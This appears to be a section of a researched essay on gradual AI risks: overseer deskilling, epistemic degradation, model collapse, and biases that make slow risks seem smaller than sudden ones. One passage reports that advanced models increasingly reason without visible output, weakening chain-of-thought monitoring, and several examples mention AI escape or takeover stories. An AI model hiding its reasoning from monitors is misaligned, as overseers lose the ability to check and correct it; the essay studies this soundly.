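A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study, but this trial used a different measure, the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This is easier to record because no laboratory has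 to confirm what the polyp is.

Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after the researchers took it away. Among the six experienced doctors, it fell from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI, then rose to 27.2% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant difference between the first and final figures in either group. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

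These results are less reassuring than they look. The less experienced doctors had over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI for about half of their colonoscopies when researchers measured their performance without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. But people who oversee AI normally keep working with it, so their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

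The evidence is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skills in only one study, the Polish one. Both colonoscopy studies also measured how well doctors do a task alone, not how well they catch an AI system's mistakes.

The longer-term danger may be in how reviewers are trained. A senior engineer who reviews AI-written code today learned by writing her own, but her successor may have spent a whole career reviewing. The company would then have reviewers who are less able to check the code, even though no individual had lost any skill. Testing the same people every year would therefore not show this decline.

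### Less reasoning to inspect

Oversight can also decay because the AI itself becomes harder to check. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have other software read it, for signs that something is wrong. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, examines how such checks could weaken. According to the institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the report draws on interviews with 25 experts and covers checks before a model's release, monitoring during its use and investigations after something has gone wrong.

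By December the institute had evidence of this. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other ways of checking models cannot yet fully replace reading their reasoning.

This kind of decay would leave few traces in a company's records. The monitoring software would still scan whatever the models wrote and log each scan. A drop in warnings could mean that the models were behaving better, or that they were writing down less of the reasoning that used to trigger warnings. The institute discovered the problem by testing the models directly, without needing an accident to reveal it.

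## How knowledge and judgement can worsen slowly

A reviewer who can no longer spot an AI system's mistakes has lost a skill her employer needs. Epistemic degradation is a broader problem, in which a whole society becomes worse at finding out what is true. People might stop practising the skills they hand to AI. Their writing and ideas might grow more alike because many of them consult the same few systems. The sources they rely on might also get worse, because fewer people contribute to them or AI text crowds out original work.

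Any of these could happen without the others. A student who writes every essay herself may still depend on an encyclopedia that nobody updates any more.

### Skills that people stop practising

Students learn mathematics largely by getting stuck and working out what to do next. When a chatbot gives them the answer, they miss this practice. Their homework looks better than before, so neither they nor their teachers have an obvious reason to worry.

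*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) tested how generative AI affects learning among nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. The experiment randomly assigned classes to a chatbot much like ChatGPT, a tutoring version that gave hints and withheld answers, or no AI. It covered four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

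During practice, grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor largely avoided this harm. In both groups, practice grades poorly reflected what the students had learned.

The experiment shows that students learned less from a few lessons, which isn't the same as losing a skill they already had. It also can't show what happens over several years. Students might fall further behind, or they might notice their bad exam results and use the chatbot more sensibly.

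More recent experiments tested adults with a better model. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised trials. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then everyone attempted three more without AI. Those who had used AI earlier solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the others.

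A flaw in the design probably caused part of that gap. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but AI could help a weak participant pass this threshold. In the second trial they screened everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In a third trial, on reading comprehension, the gap was 76% against 89%.

In the second trial, most people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had not been given AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with, although the groups had scored about equally beforehand. All three trials lasted around 15 minutes and tested people only immediately afterwards, so they did not measure whether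 the effect lasted.

Studies with a longer follow-up have produced conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two of them. In one, by André Barcaui, students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In the other, by Contractor and Reyes, students with access to AI did better on an unaided test, enough to lift an average student above about 61% of the comparison group. Most of that gain remained after a week. The gain was largest among students who had asked the AI to explain things, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it.

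A Stanford review from November 2026 shows that little of the research can settle the matter. Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education, of which 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were randomised trials or similar designs, but only 32 met that standard.

Across the 52 papers, students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it produce their work, but neither use helped consistently. The Turkish experiment seems to support giving hints instead of answers, but even that advice is uncertain. In one trial with 199 American college students, those who got the correct answer and an explanation straight away did better than those whose chatbot made them work through hints first.

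The reviewers found gains that lasted up to a week but no evidence on whether AI tools improve learning in the long term. Most participants were learning something new or doing short exercises, unlike the Polish endoscopists, who found fewer adenomas in a procedure they had mastered long before. Researchers therefore know very little about how ten years of using a chatbot affects an adult's judgement, though they know quite a lot about its effects on short-term learning.

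### Better ideas that are more alike

If 500 students ask the same chatbot for an essay topic, each may get a better topic than she would have thought of, but many will get similar ones. The students won't notice, because each sees only her own.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who received story ideas from AI wrote stories that readers rated more highly, but the stories resembled one another more than those of writers working alone. Researchers have since tried to find out which uses of AI cause this convergence.

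In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked people to invent metaphors. Some worked without AI, some received metaphors from AI, and some came up with their own and used AI only to help explain them. Software then scored how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic, so higher scores meant less variety.

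| | No AI | AI supplies the idea | AI polishes the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

AI ideas made metaphors more alike among both native and non-native speakers. Non-native speakers had produced more varied metaphors on their own, but AI ideas nearly erased that difference. Polishing had little effect on the metaphors but pushed the explanations towards a common style. Independent judges rated the writers who had used AI ideas as more creative, so each writer had a reason to use them even though they reduced variety overall.

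Variety matters most when people need one excellent idea and can throw the rest away. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI's product ideas were better on average than people's, but more alike. A company that needs only one successful product might therefore do better with ideas that are worse on average but more varied.

Laboratory tasks may exaggerate the problem, because participants have little reason to stand out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) instead examined real work, using 61,565 programs that people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning site. Programmers often pick an arbitrary number, called a seed, so that the random steps in their program give the same results each time. Many choose 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from roughly 42% when ChatGPT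 came out to 91.9% in May 2026.

The wording of the code also became more uniform. Burtch found no such trend in how contestants approached the problems, although contests with more AI-written code showed slightly less variety in approach on one of his two measures. He suggests that people's work converges in whatever they leave to the AI. For example, a contestant may choose her own method but let the AI name her variables. If he is right, approaches will stay varied only as long as people keep choosing their own, which contests reward them for doing.

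AI models can change what a text means even when asked only for small edits. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three AI models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students' own revisions were small and went in different directions. The AI revisions were larger and shifted the essays in a common direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections.

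The same paper reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on AI were nearly 70% more likely to write an essay that took no side. This result is weaker because participants with access to AI chose how much to use it, and those with no opinion on the question may have been more likely to rely on it heavily.

### Fewer contributors and more recycled text

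When a programmer asks a chatbot a question instead of posting it on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, only she sees the answer. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on the site.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of where this could lead. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. For example, an investor has to understand how shares and bonds work and how much risk she can afford. She learns both through the same effort, and some of what she learns adds to the general knowledge that other people share.

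If AI tells people what to do in their own situations, they can make better decisions with less effort. But they then add less to general knowledge, and most of the harm falls on others. As general knowledge shrinks, effort becomes less useful, so people make even less of it. If they cut back readily enough and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though everyone still gets excellent personal advice. Past a certain point, more accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run.

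The model shows how such a collapse could happen, but not that one is under way. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* objects that the result depends on how readily people cut back their effort, which nobody has measured. It also criticises the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and his co-authors do consider a version in which AI adds some. In that version, the trap remains unless AI can fully replace human effort, but some general knowledge survives.

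There is better evidence that people visit sources less. In May 2024 Google began showing users in the United States AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above search results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German and French versions of the same articles. Most readers of those versions lived in countries that didn't have the summaries yet. Visits to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million a month.

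The effect on an individual search may be much larger, since many visits to English Wikipedia come from outside the United States or from searches without a summary. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which the summaries cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. People rarely follow the summaries' own links either. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), 900 American users clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

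Lost visits matter most to news sites that pay their reporters from advertising. Wikipedia depends on volunteers, and it can lose readers without losing editors. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) found that activity on English Wikipedia dropped when ChatGPT came out, but found no lasting change in the trend on the pages where editors coordinate their work. AI can also help volunteers write. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that an AI tool called WikiVault greatly expanded articles on Korean Wikipedia, and that much of the new text was still there weeks or months later.

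AI text is spreading across the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026, about 24% of the pages that automated crawlers can collect contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least central, which include small businesses and personal pages. These figures don't show that people are writing less. If AI adds 24 pages to 76 written by people, the AI share is 24% even though no human page has disappeared.

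Some AI-generated text ends up in the training data of later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each model on the output of the one before. Over several generations, the output lost its rarer features and then turned into nonsense.

Rare things disappear first because of chance. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease. If a model writes 1,000 new documents and mentions the disease at the same rate, there is a 37% chance that none will mention it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A model trained only on those documents could not then learn that the disease exists, and neither could any model trained only on its output.

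Later work found that the risk of collapse depends heavily on whether developers keep the original data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simple statistical model, that collapse is unavoidable if AI output completely replaces real data in each generation, but finds that it is no longer unavoidable if even 1% of the data is real. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a more worrying result that as little as 0.1% AI-generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two results are compatible because a model can stop improving without collapsing.

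Developers can store text from before ChatGPT and filter what they collect now. This protects old knowledge, but a model can't learn what happened at last week's council meeting unless someone attended and wrote a report.

### No population without AI

AI also makes some people better informed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The researchers had told the model to argue against the theory, so a chatbot with other instructions might strengthen such beliefs. Given both gains like this and the worse exam results, AI's net effect on what people know could be positive or negative.

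To find out whether AI has worsened a society's knowledge and judgement, researchers would need to compare that society with the same society without AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to define deskilling in individuals. People have lost skill if they make worse decisions without AI than they would have made had they never used it. In a trial, researchers can use a control group to see what would have happened otherwise, but they have no such group for a whole country. People who avoid AI would be a poor control group because they differ from those who use it and still read articles that AI helped to write.

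Trials can also miss a loss that everyone shares. Suppose years of using chatbots have lowered the average score on a reasoning test from 80 to 70. A researcher gives half of her participants an AI assistant for an hour, then tests everyone without it. The AI group scores 68 and the control group 70, so she reports a two-point loss. Her comparison cannot detect the earlier ten-point loss because it affected both groups equally.

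Sometimes AI reaches one group or one kind of task first, which temporarily gives researchers a comparison. The German and French editions of Wikipedia provided one until Google began introducing AI Overviews in the European Union in early 2025. Walker and colleagues describe another comparison, from the working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which used records from an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on text-based practice problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. They also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. One of the researchers, Rismanchian, told FutureEd that the same thing might be happening in writing and science. But this comparison is no longer useful once students can give graphs to a chatbot just as easily, and it would not reveal a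 decline shared by both kinds of problem.

Comparing scores over time is also difficult. If schools rewrite their exams to allow AI or to make cheating harder, scores from before and after the change no longer measure the same thing. If they keep the old exam, scores may fall only because students have stopped practising something they no longer need, such as long division by hand.

A measure can mislead even when nobody changes it. Fengming Liu had found that conservatives' comments on the discussion site Reddit seemed to become more alike after late 2022, compared with the earlier trend. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) then showed that the similarity score behind this finding mostly reflected the length of the comments. Replacing each comment with a random one of about the same length still produced 81% of the original difference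 between conservatives and liberals. The score also made technical sites on the Stack Exchange network look more uniform after ChatGPT, when their answers had only grown longer. Doshi and Hauser's finding about short stories held up much better because their experiment had a control group, though one common statistical correction reversed it.

The people who would have to notice a decline may also be poor judges of it. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI in the Turkish experiment overestimated how much they had learned, while teachers tended to worry too much and dismiss AI's advantages. Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that people who get used to answers in seconds come to see unaided work as unusually hard. This would be a shifting baseline within a single person, who would blame the task instead of her lack of practice.

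Institutions can have the same problem. AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews put less weight on whether a paper was clear and important, and gave scores one point higher on average. If the papers got worse while more reviewers relied on AI, the average score could still go up.

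## How missing examples change the judged size of a risk

The neglect claim rests on the idea that people judge a slow decline by thinking of examples when nobody has a reliable measure of it. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1970s, mostly on everyday subjects such as fatal diseases and cars that won't start.

### Recalling a case or imagining one

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, wrote that people using the availability heuristic can recall an example they have come across or heard about, or imagine one.

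In a test of recall, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some heard the names of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. When the researchers asked whether the list contained more women or more men, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

To study how people judge frequency from imagined examples, the researchers asked how many different committees of two, or of eight, a group of ten people could form. Nobody remembers such committees, so people have to imagine some. Pairs are easier to imagine, and the median answer was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The true number is 45 in both cases, because each choice of two members leaves a different set of eight.

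Nobody can recall an AI takeover or a completed loss of human influence, so recall matters mainly for the smaller events that could lead to either. People may remember reading about an AI-assisted cyberattack, but they are unlikely to remember a month when a company's reviewers caught fewer mistakes than usual.

### Estimating causes of death

The best-known evidence on recall comes from Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They showed 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, pairs drawn from 41 causes of death, and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans and how many times more. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but 20% of the students chose stroke. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes.

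Another 74 students estimated the yearly deaths from each cause directly. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) compares these estimates with the number of deaths that a local Oregon newspaper reported over about six months.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin poisoning | 1 | 102 | 0 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 564 | 36 |
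| Homicide | 18,860 | 5,582 | 278 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 1,476 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 7,109 | 12 |

The students generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, whether dramatic or not. One explanation is that people start from a middling number and don't adjust it enough. The students underestimated homicide by a factor of more than three, which doesn't fit the popular claim that people overestimate dramatic deaths and underestimate quiet ones.

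Apart from that general error, people's estimates also depended on how dramatic a cause of death was. Homicide killed about half as many people as diabetes, but the students' average estimate for homicide was nearly four times their estimate for diabetes. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that estimates for "quiet killers" such as asthma, diabetes and stroke were low even compared with people's usual estimates for causes of that size. The students and the League members made very similar mistakes.

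Vitamin poisoning killed about one American a year and the newspaper never mentioned it, yet the average estimate of the death toll was about a hundred times too high. A lack of memorable cases therefore doesn't guarantee that people will underestimate a risk. If slow AI risks are small, people might overestimate them even if they can't name an example.

Newspapers seem an obvious source of the errors. Homicide was 23% less common than suicide, but the Oregon newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often, and only 32% of the students knew that suicide killed more people. Across all 41 causes of death, the students' estimates closely followed the number of deaths reported in newspapers, even after the researchers controlled for the actual number of deaths.

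But Slovic and colleagues point out that newspapers may also print what their readers already consider important. Later research has found only limited support for the idea that people's errors reflect the media's. People seem to consider where their examples come from, such as whether they knew a victim or heard about them in the news.

The people who made these errors were often very sure of themselves. In a follow-up, 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned one group that memorable and well-publicised deaths tend to seem more common than they are and asked them to correct for this, but the group did no better than people who had received no warning. In a second attempt, people saw the earlier wrong answers and tried to improve them. Those who also received an explanation of the bias improved 53.8%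 of the answers, compared with 52.4% for those who didn't. Simply telling officials that they overlook slow risks may therefore achieve little.

### A disease that is hard to picture

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students were more likely to predict a win for the candidate they had imagined winning.

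*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) tested what happens when an event is hard to picture. The researchers told students that a disease was spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that are easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others read about symptoms that are hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Some only read the description, and others also had to imagine having the disease.

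Students who imagined having the easily pictured symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. Imagining the hard-to-picture symptoms had the opposite effect, apparently because students took their difficulty picturing the disease as a sign that they wouldn't get it. However, most people have had headaches, so the easily pictured symptoms may have seemed likelier partly because they were familiar.

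Epistemic degradation is hard to picture, more like an inflamed liver than a headache. If the finding carries over, asking people to imagine a society that has slowly become worse at finding out what is true could make them worry less, unless they are also given something they can picture.

Asking people for more examples of something can also make them less convinced of it. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1991) asked people to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six, although they had listed more evidence. The difficulty of finding twelve examples made them doubt that they were assertive. Someone who tries to list ten ways AI could weaken a parliament, and gets stuck after four, might similarly conclude that the danger is small.

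A sudden risk can get attention because it is easy to imagine, even when no case exists. In the 1970s, scientists said publicly that research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, might create dangerous microbes. According to a contemporary account in *Facts vs. Fears*, the most frightening scenarios got the widest publicity, and people often forgot during the debate that the dangers were hypothetical. Some leading scientists soon regretted mentioning them.

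### What people miss when a list is incomplete

People may leave a vague risk off a list entirely. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this problem in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs showed reasons a car might not start. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine and mischief, such as vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

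The 93 people who saw the full tree of reasons a car might fail to start attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief combined, and 7.8% to "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without those three branches. If they had noticed the gap, they would have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14%. They spread most of the missing share over the causes still listed, so the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. In a repeat of the study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

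Car mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. They put 21.5% under "all other problems", while the answers of mechanics who had the full tree implied 44.1%. Expertise seems to have helped, though both groups of mechanics were small. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while ordinary people moved about 16%, so Slovic and colleagues are a little harsh in calling the mechanics almost as insensitive as ordinary people.

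A government's list of AI risks might include cyberattacks, engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and "other". If its readers behave like the people in this study, they will give "other" too little weight and the named risks too much, even if they don't find slow risks boring.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested two possible explanations besides missing examples. People may be unsure where a cause belongs, and so put a faulty starter motor under "battery" when they can't find a better place for it. They may also trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Similarly, an official who sees no mention of the erosion of oversight in an expert report may reasonably assume that the experts considered it and decided it was minor.

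Experts can also be slow to notice harm that builds up gradually. *Facts vs. Fears* gives the example of coal power. People had long counted accidents to miners among its harms, but were slow to discover that acid rain was damaging lakes and forests.

### How dividing a risk makes it look larger

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of why descriptions matter. They proposed that people attach a probability to the description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Each description A has some support, written s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. If exactly one of two descriptions, A and B, must be true, then the judged probability of A is

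P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose a woman is certain that people will lose control of their future to AI, either through a takeover or through a slow loss of influence. She has read three takeover stories, in which an AI escapes from a laboratory, seizes an army's weapons or releases a virus. Each story has a support of 2, for a total of 6, while slow loss of influence is a single item with a support of 3. She therefore gives the slow risk a probability of 3/(6 + 3), or 33%.

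A colleague then divides the slow risk into a loss of influence over the economy, over the state and over culture. She gives each of these a support of 2. Her probability for the slow risk is now 6/(6 + 6), or 50%, though she has received no new evidence.

This doesn't make 50% the right answer. If the colleague had found six parts worth 2 each, the slow risk would have reached 67%. The formula describes how people judge, so we can use it to show that uneven detail distorts a comparison, but not to determine the correct probability. Dividing every risk into the same number of parts isn't necessarily fair either, since some things can happen in more ways than others.

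It also matters how the colleague presents the parts. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, set out the theory's assumption for a description A that covers two possibilities, A₁ and A₂:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the parts of a general description within one question tends to raise the support people give it, and asking about each part separately raises it further. If a single question named the economy, the state and culture, the woman might give them a joint support of 5 instead of 6, and the slow risk would come to 45%.

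People underestimate possibilities most when nobody names them. Brenner and Koehler describe an earlier experiment in which people read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each one was to be guilty. Exactly one suspect was guilty, so the five probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to more because people judging one suspect gave too little weight to the other four as a group. The total rose further when people received more incriminating information about all five.

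To explain this, the researchers proposed that people multiply the support for "anyone else" by a weight, w = 1 − βs(A), where s(A) is the support for the suspect in question and β is a positive number. The stronger the case against one suspect, the less carefully people consider the rest. Suppose takeover and slow loss of influence each have a support of 6, and β is 0.05. Someone asked about takeover multiplies the support for slow loss of influence by 0.7, which leaves 4.2, and puts the probability of takeover at 6/10.2, or 59%, instead of 50%.

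The same calculation gives slow loss of influence 59% if the question is about that risk instead. Whether people underrate slow AI risks may therefore depend on which risk a question names. Surveys that ask about slow risks by name could miss that people neglect them when nobody mentions them.

Dividing a risk into parts doesn't always make it seem more likely. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) tested this with 162 British and American students in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*. One example described Sarah, an energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets, others how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and others "horses or some other types of pets".

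The average judgement across all such examples was 56.2 out of 100 when the question named no particular case. Naming a plausible case, such as tarantulas, left it almost unchanged at 57.3. Naming an implausible one, such as horses, lowered it to 44.6, although the question still covered the same possibilities.

The researchers suggest that people sometimes average the support for the parts instead of adding it. This would reverse the effect of dividing up the slow AI risk. Three takeover stories worth 2 each would have an average support of 2, so slow loss of influence, with a support of 3, would start at 60%. Dividing it into three parts worth 2 each would lower it to 50%. People may be more likely to average when they judge how well a case fits a description, as with Sarah, and to add when they think about how often things happen. It isn't obvious which they do when they think about the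 future of AI.

One weak example can harm a good argument. In Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario, hackers break into homes through smart refrigerators. Some readers may find this silly and think the entire scenario less likely as a result.

The same experiment raises a problem for the availability heuristic. Before answering the general question, some students spent a minute memorising a list of words that included the unusual case. The case must have been fresh in their minds, but their average judgement was 55.0, almost the same as for students who had seen no list. An example apparently changed judgements only when it was part of the question.

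Changing how people judge a risk may not change what they do. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) reports that people gave higher estimates of the carbon emissions from travel when the researchers broke the journey's description into parts, but this had no direct effect on whether they switched from flying to taking the train. People could likewise come to rate slow AI risks higher without spending more time or money on them.

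### Comparing the present with the recent past

People can also underestimate a slow change that they experience every day. In 1995, the biologist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. They measured only the losses since then, so the field lost sight of how many fish there had once been. Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome".

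Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) estimated that people's baseline for normal weather comes mainly from the previous two to eight years, so it can shift within a few years. They analysed more than two billion tweets that people in the United States posted between 2014 and 2016, and found that people tweeted less about temperatures that were unusual for the place and season if their area had had similar ones in recent years.

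People did not seem to have adapted to the weather, because extreme temperatures still made their tweets more negative after they had stopped remarking on the temperature. A fall in complaints about a slow harm is therefore poor evidence that the harm has stopped. But a person who no longer tweets about hot days may still know that the climate is warming.

The effect of a moving baseline is easy to calculate. Suppose something gets worse by d points every year, and a man compares the present with the average of the previous k years. Those years were better than the present by d, 2d, 3d and so on up to kd points. The average of these differences, which is the gap he sees, is

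d(k + 1)/2

If d is 3 points and k is 5 years, the gap is 3 × 6/2 = 9 points. The gap stays the same however long the decline goes on, because the formula doesn't include the number of years since the decline began.

| Years since the decline began | Total loss | Gap he sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 15 | 9 |
| 10 | 30 | 9 |
| 20 | 60 | 9 |

For the first few years, his baseline still includes some years before the decline, so the gap grows. After that the gap stays at 9 points, even when the total loss has reached 60. He notices how fast things are getting worse but not how much has been lost. If the decline stopped after 20 years, the gap would shrink to nothing over the next five, and he would think things were back to normal although none of the 60 points had returned.

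A gap of 9 points is noticeable, so he might say every year that things used to be better. He would miss the decline entirely only if ordinary ups and downs were large enough to hide it. For example, if a test score usually varies by 10 or 15 points from year to year, he could easily attribute a 9-point gap to chance. Shifting baselines therefore better explain why people underestimate the total of a slow loss than why they might not notice it at all.

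A shifting baseline can mislead even someone who remembers examples well, so this man needs an old measurement. Another dramatic case would be of little use to him.

### Whether vividness makes a difference

Many versions of the neglect claim assume that people give vivid information more weight than dull information, but the evidence for this is surprisingly poor. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the research in 1982 and found that most experiments had shown no such effect. Colourful language generally changed people's judgements no more than plain language did, and adding pictures usually made little difference.

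Stories about individuals were the main exception, since they often influenced people more than statistics did. This may be because people use statistics poorly, in which case a dull story would work as well as a vivid one. The finding also doesn't always hold up. In a well-known experiment published in 2007, Deborah Small and colleagues found that people gave more than twice as much to charity after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about hunger. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and found no such difference.

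Taylor and Thompson suspected that vividness might matter more outside the laboratory. Participants in an experiment usually read whatever the researcher gives them, so a dull message gets as much attention as a vivid one. In ordinary life the two compete for attention, and people may never read the dull one.

Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly (1993) tested messages on people who had no particular reason to pay attention and found that vivid versions were less persuasive than plain ones. The striking details seem to have distracted people from the argument. Jérôme Blondé and Fabien Girandola (2016) combined the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis and found that the effect of vividness on persuasion was weak and depended on the circumstances.

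The causes-of-death study is also inconclusive. People overestimated deaths from catastrophes such as floods and tornadoes, but Lichtenstein and colleagues note the opposite effect in earlier laboratory experiments, where people thought words for easily pictured things were less common than equally common abstract words.

A later study led by Rebecca Collins (1988), which Taylor and Thompson also worked on, suggests why the idea is so popular. People expected colourful messages to be more persuasive, but those messages changed their own opinions no more than plain ones did. People who claim that slow AI risks are neglected may be doing the same thing when they assume that killer robots have swayed everyone else's judgement.

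This weakens step 2 of the neglect claim if "exemplar" means only a dramatic example. The evidence is better for errors that come from leaving a risk off a list or describing it in less detail than other risks, though those results also depend on which examples people see. People who compare a vivid risk with a dull one may judge them reasonably well if both are described in equal detail. An official whose list names five kinds of attack and ends with "other" is in a worse position. Replacing "other" with a plain description of how oversight erodes would probably help her more than a frightening story about it.

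## How records, laws and careers favour single events

Even an official with flawless judgement could overlook slow harms, because she can't weigh a harm that nobody has recorded. She learns about AI risks from incident reports, legal duties, newspapers and expert advice, and much of this information reaches her only after something has happened on a particular day.

### What counts as an incident

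Researchers who study AI incidents often use three public databases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions of an incident. The AI Incident Database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. The AIAAIC Repository, which also collects controversies about algorithms and automation, defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor with a broader definition, which includes "an event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to certain kinds of harm, such as injury or a violation of human rights.

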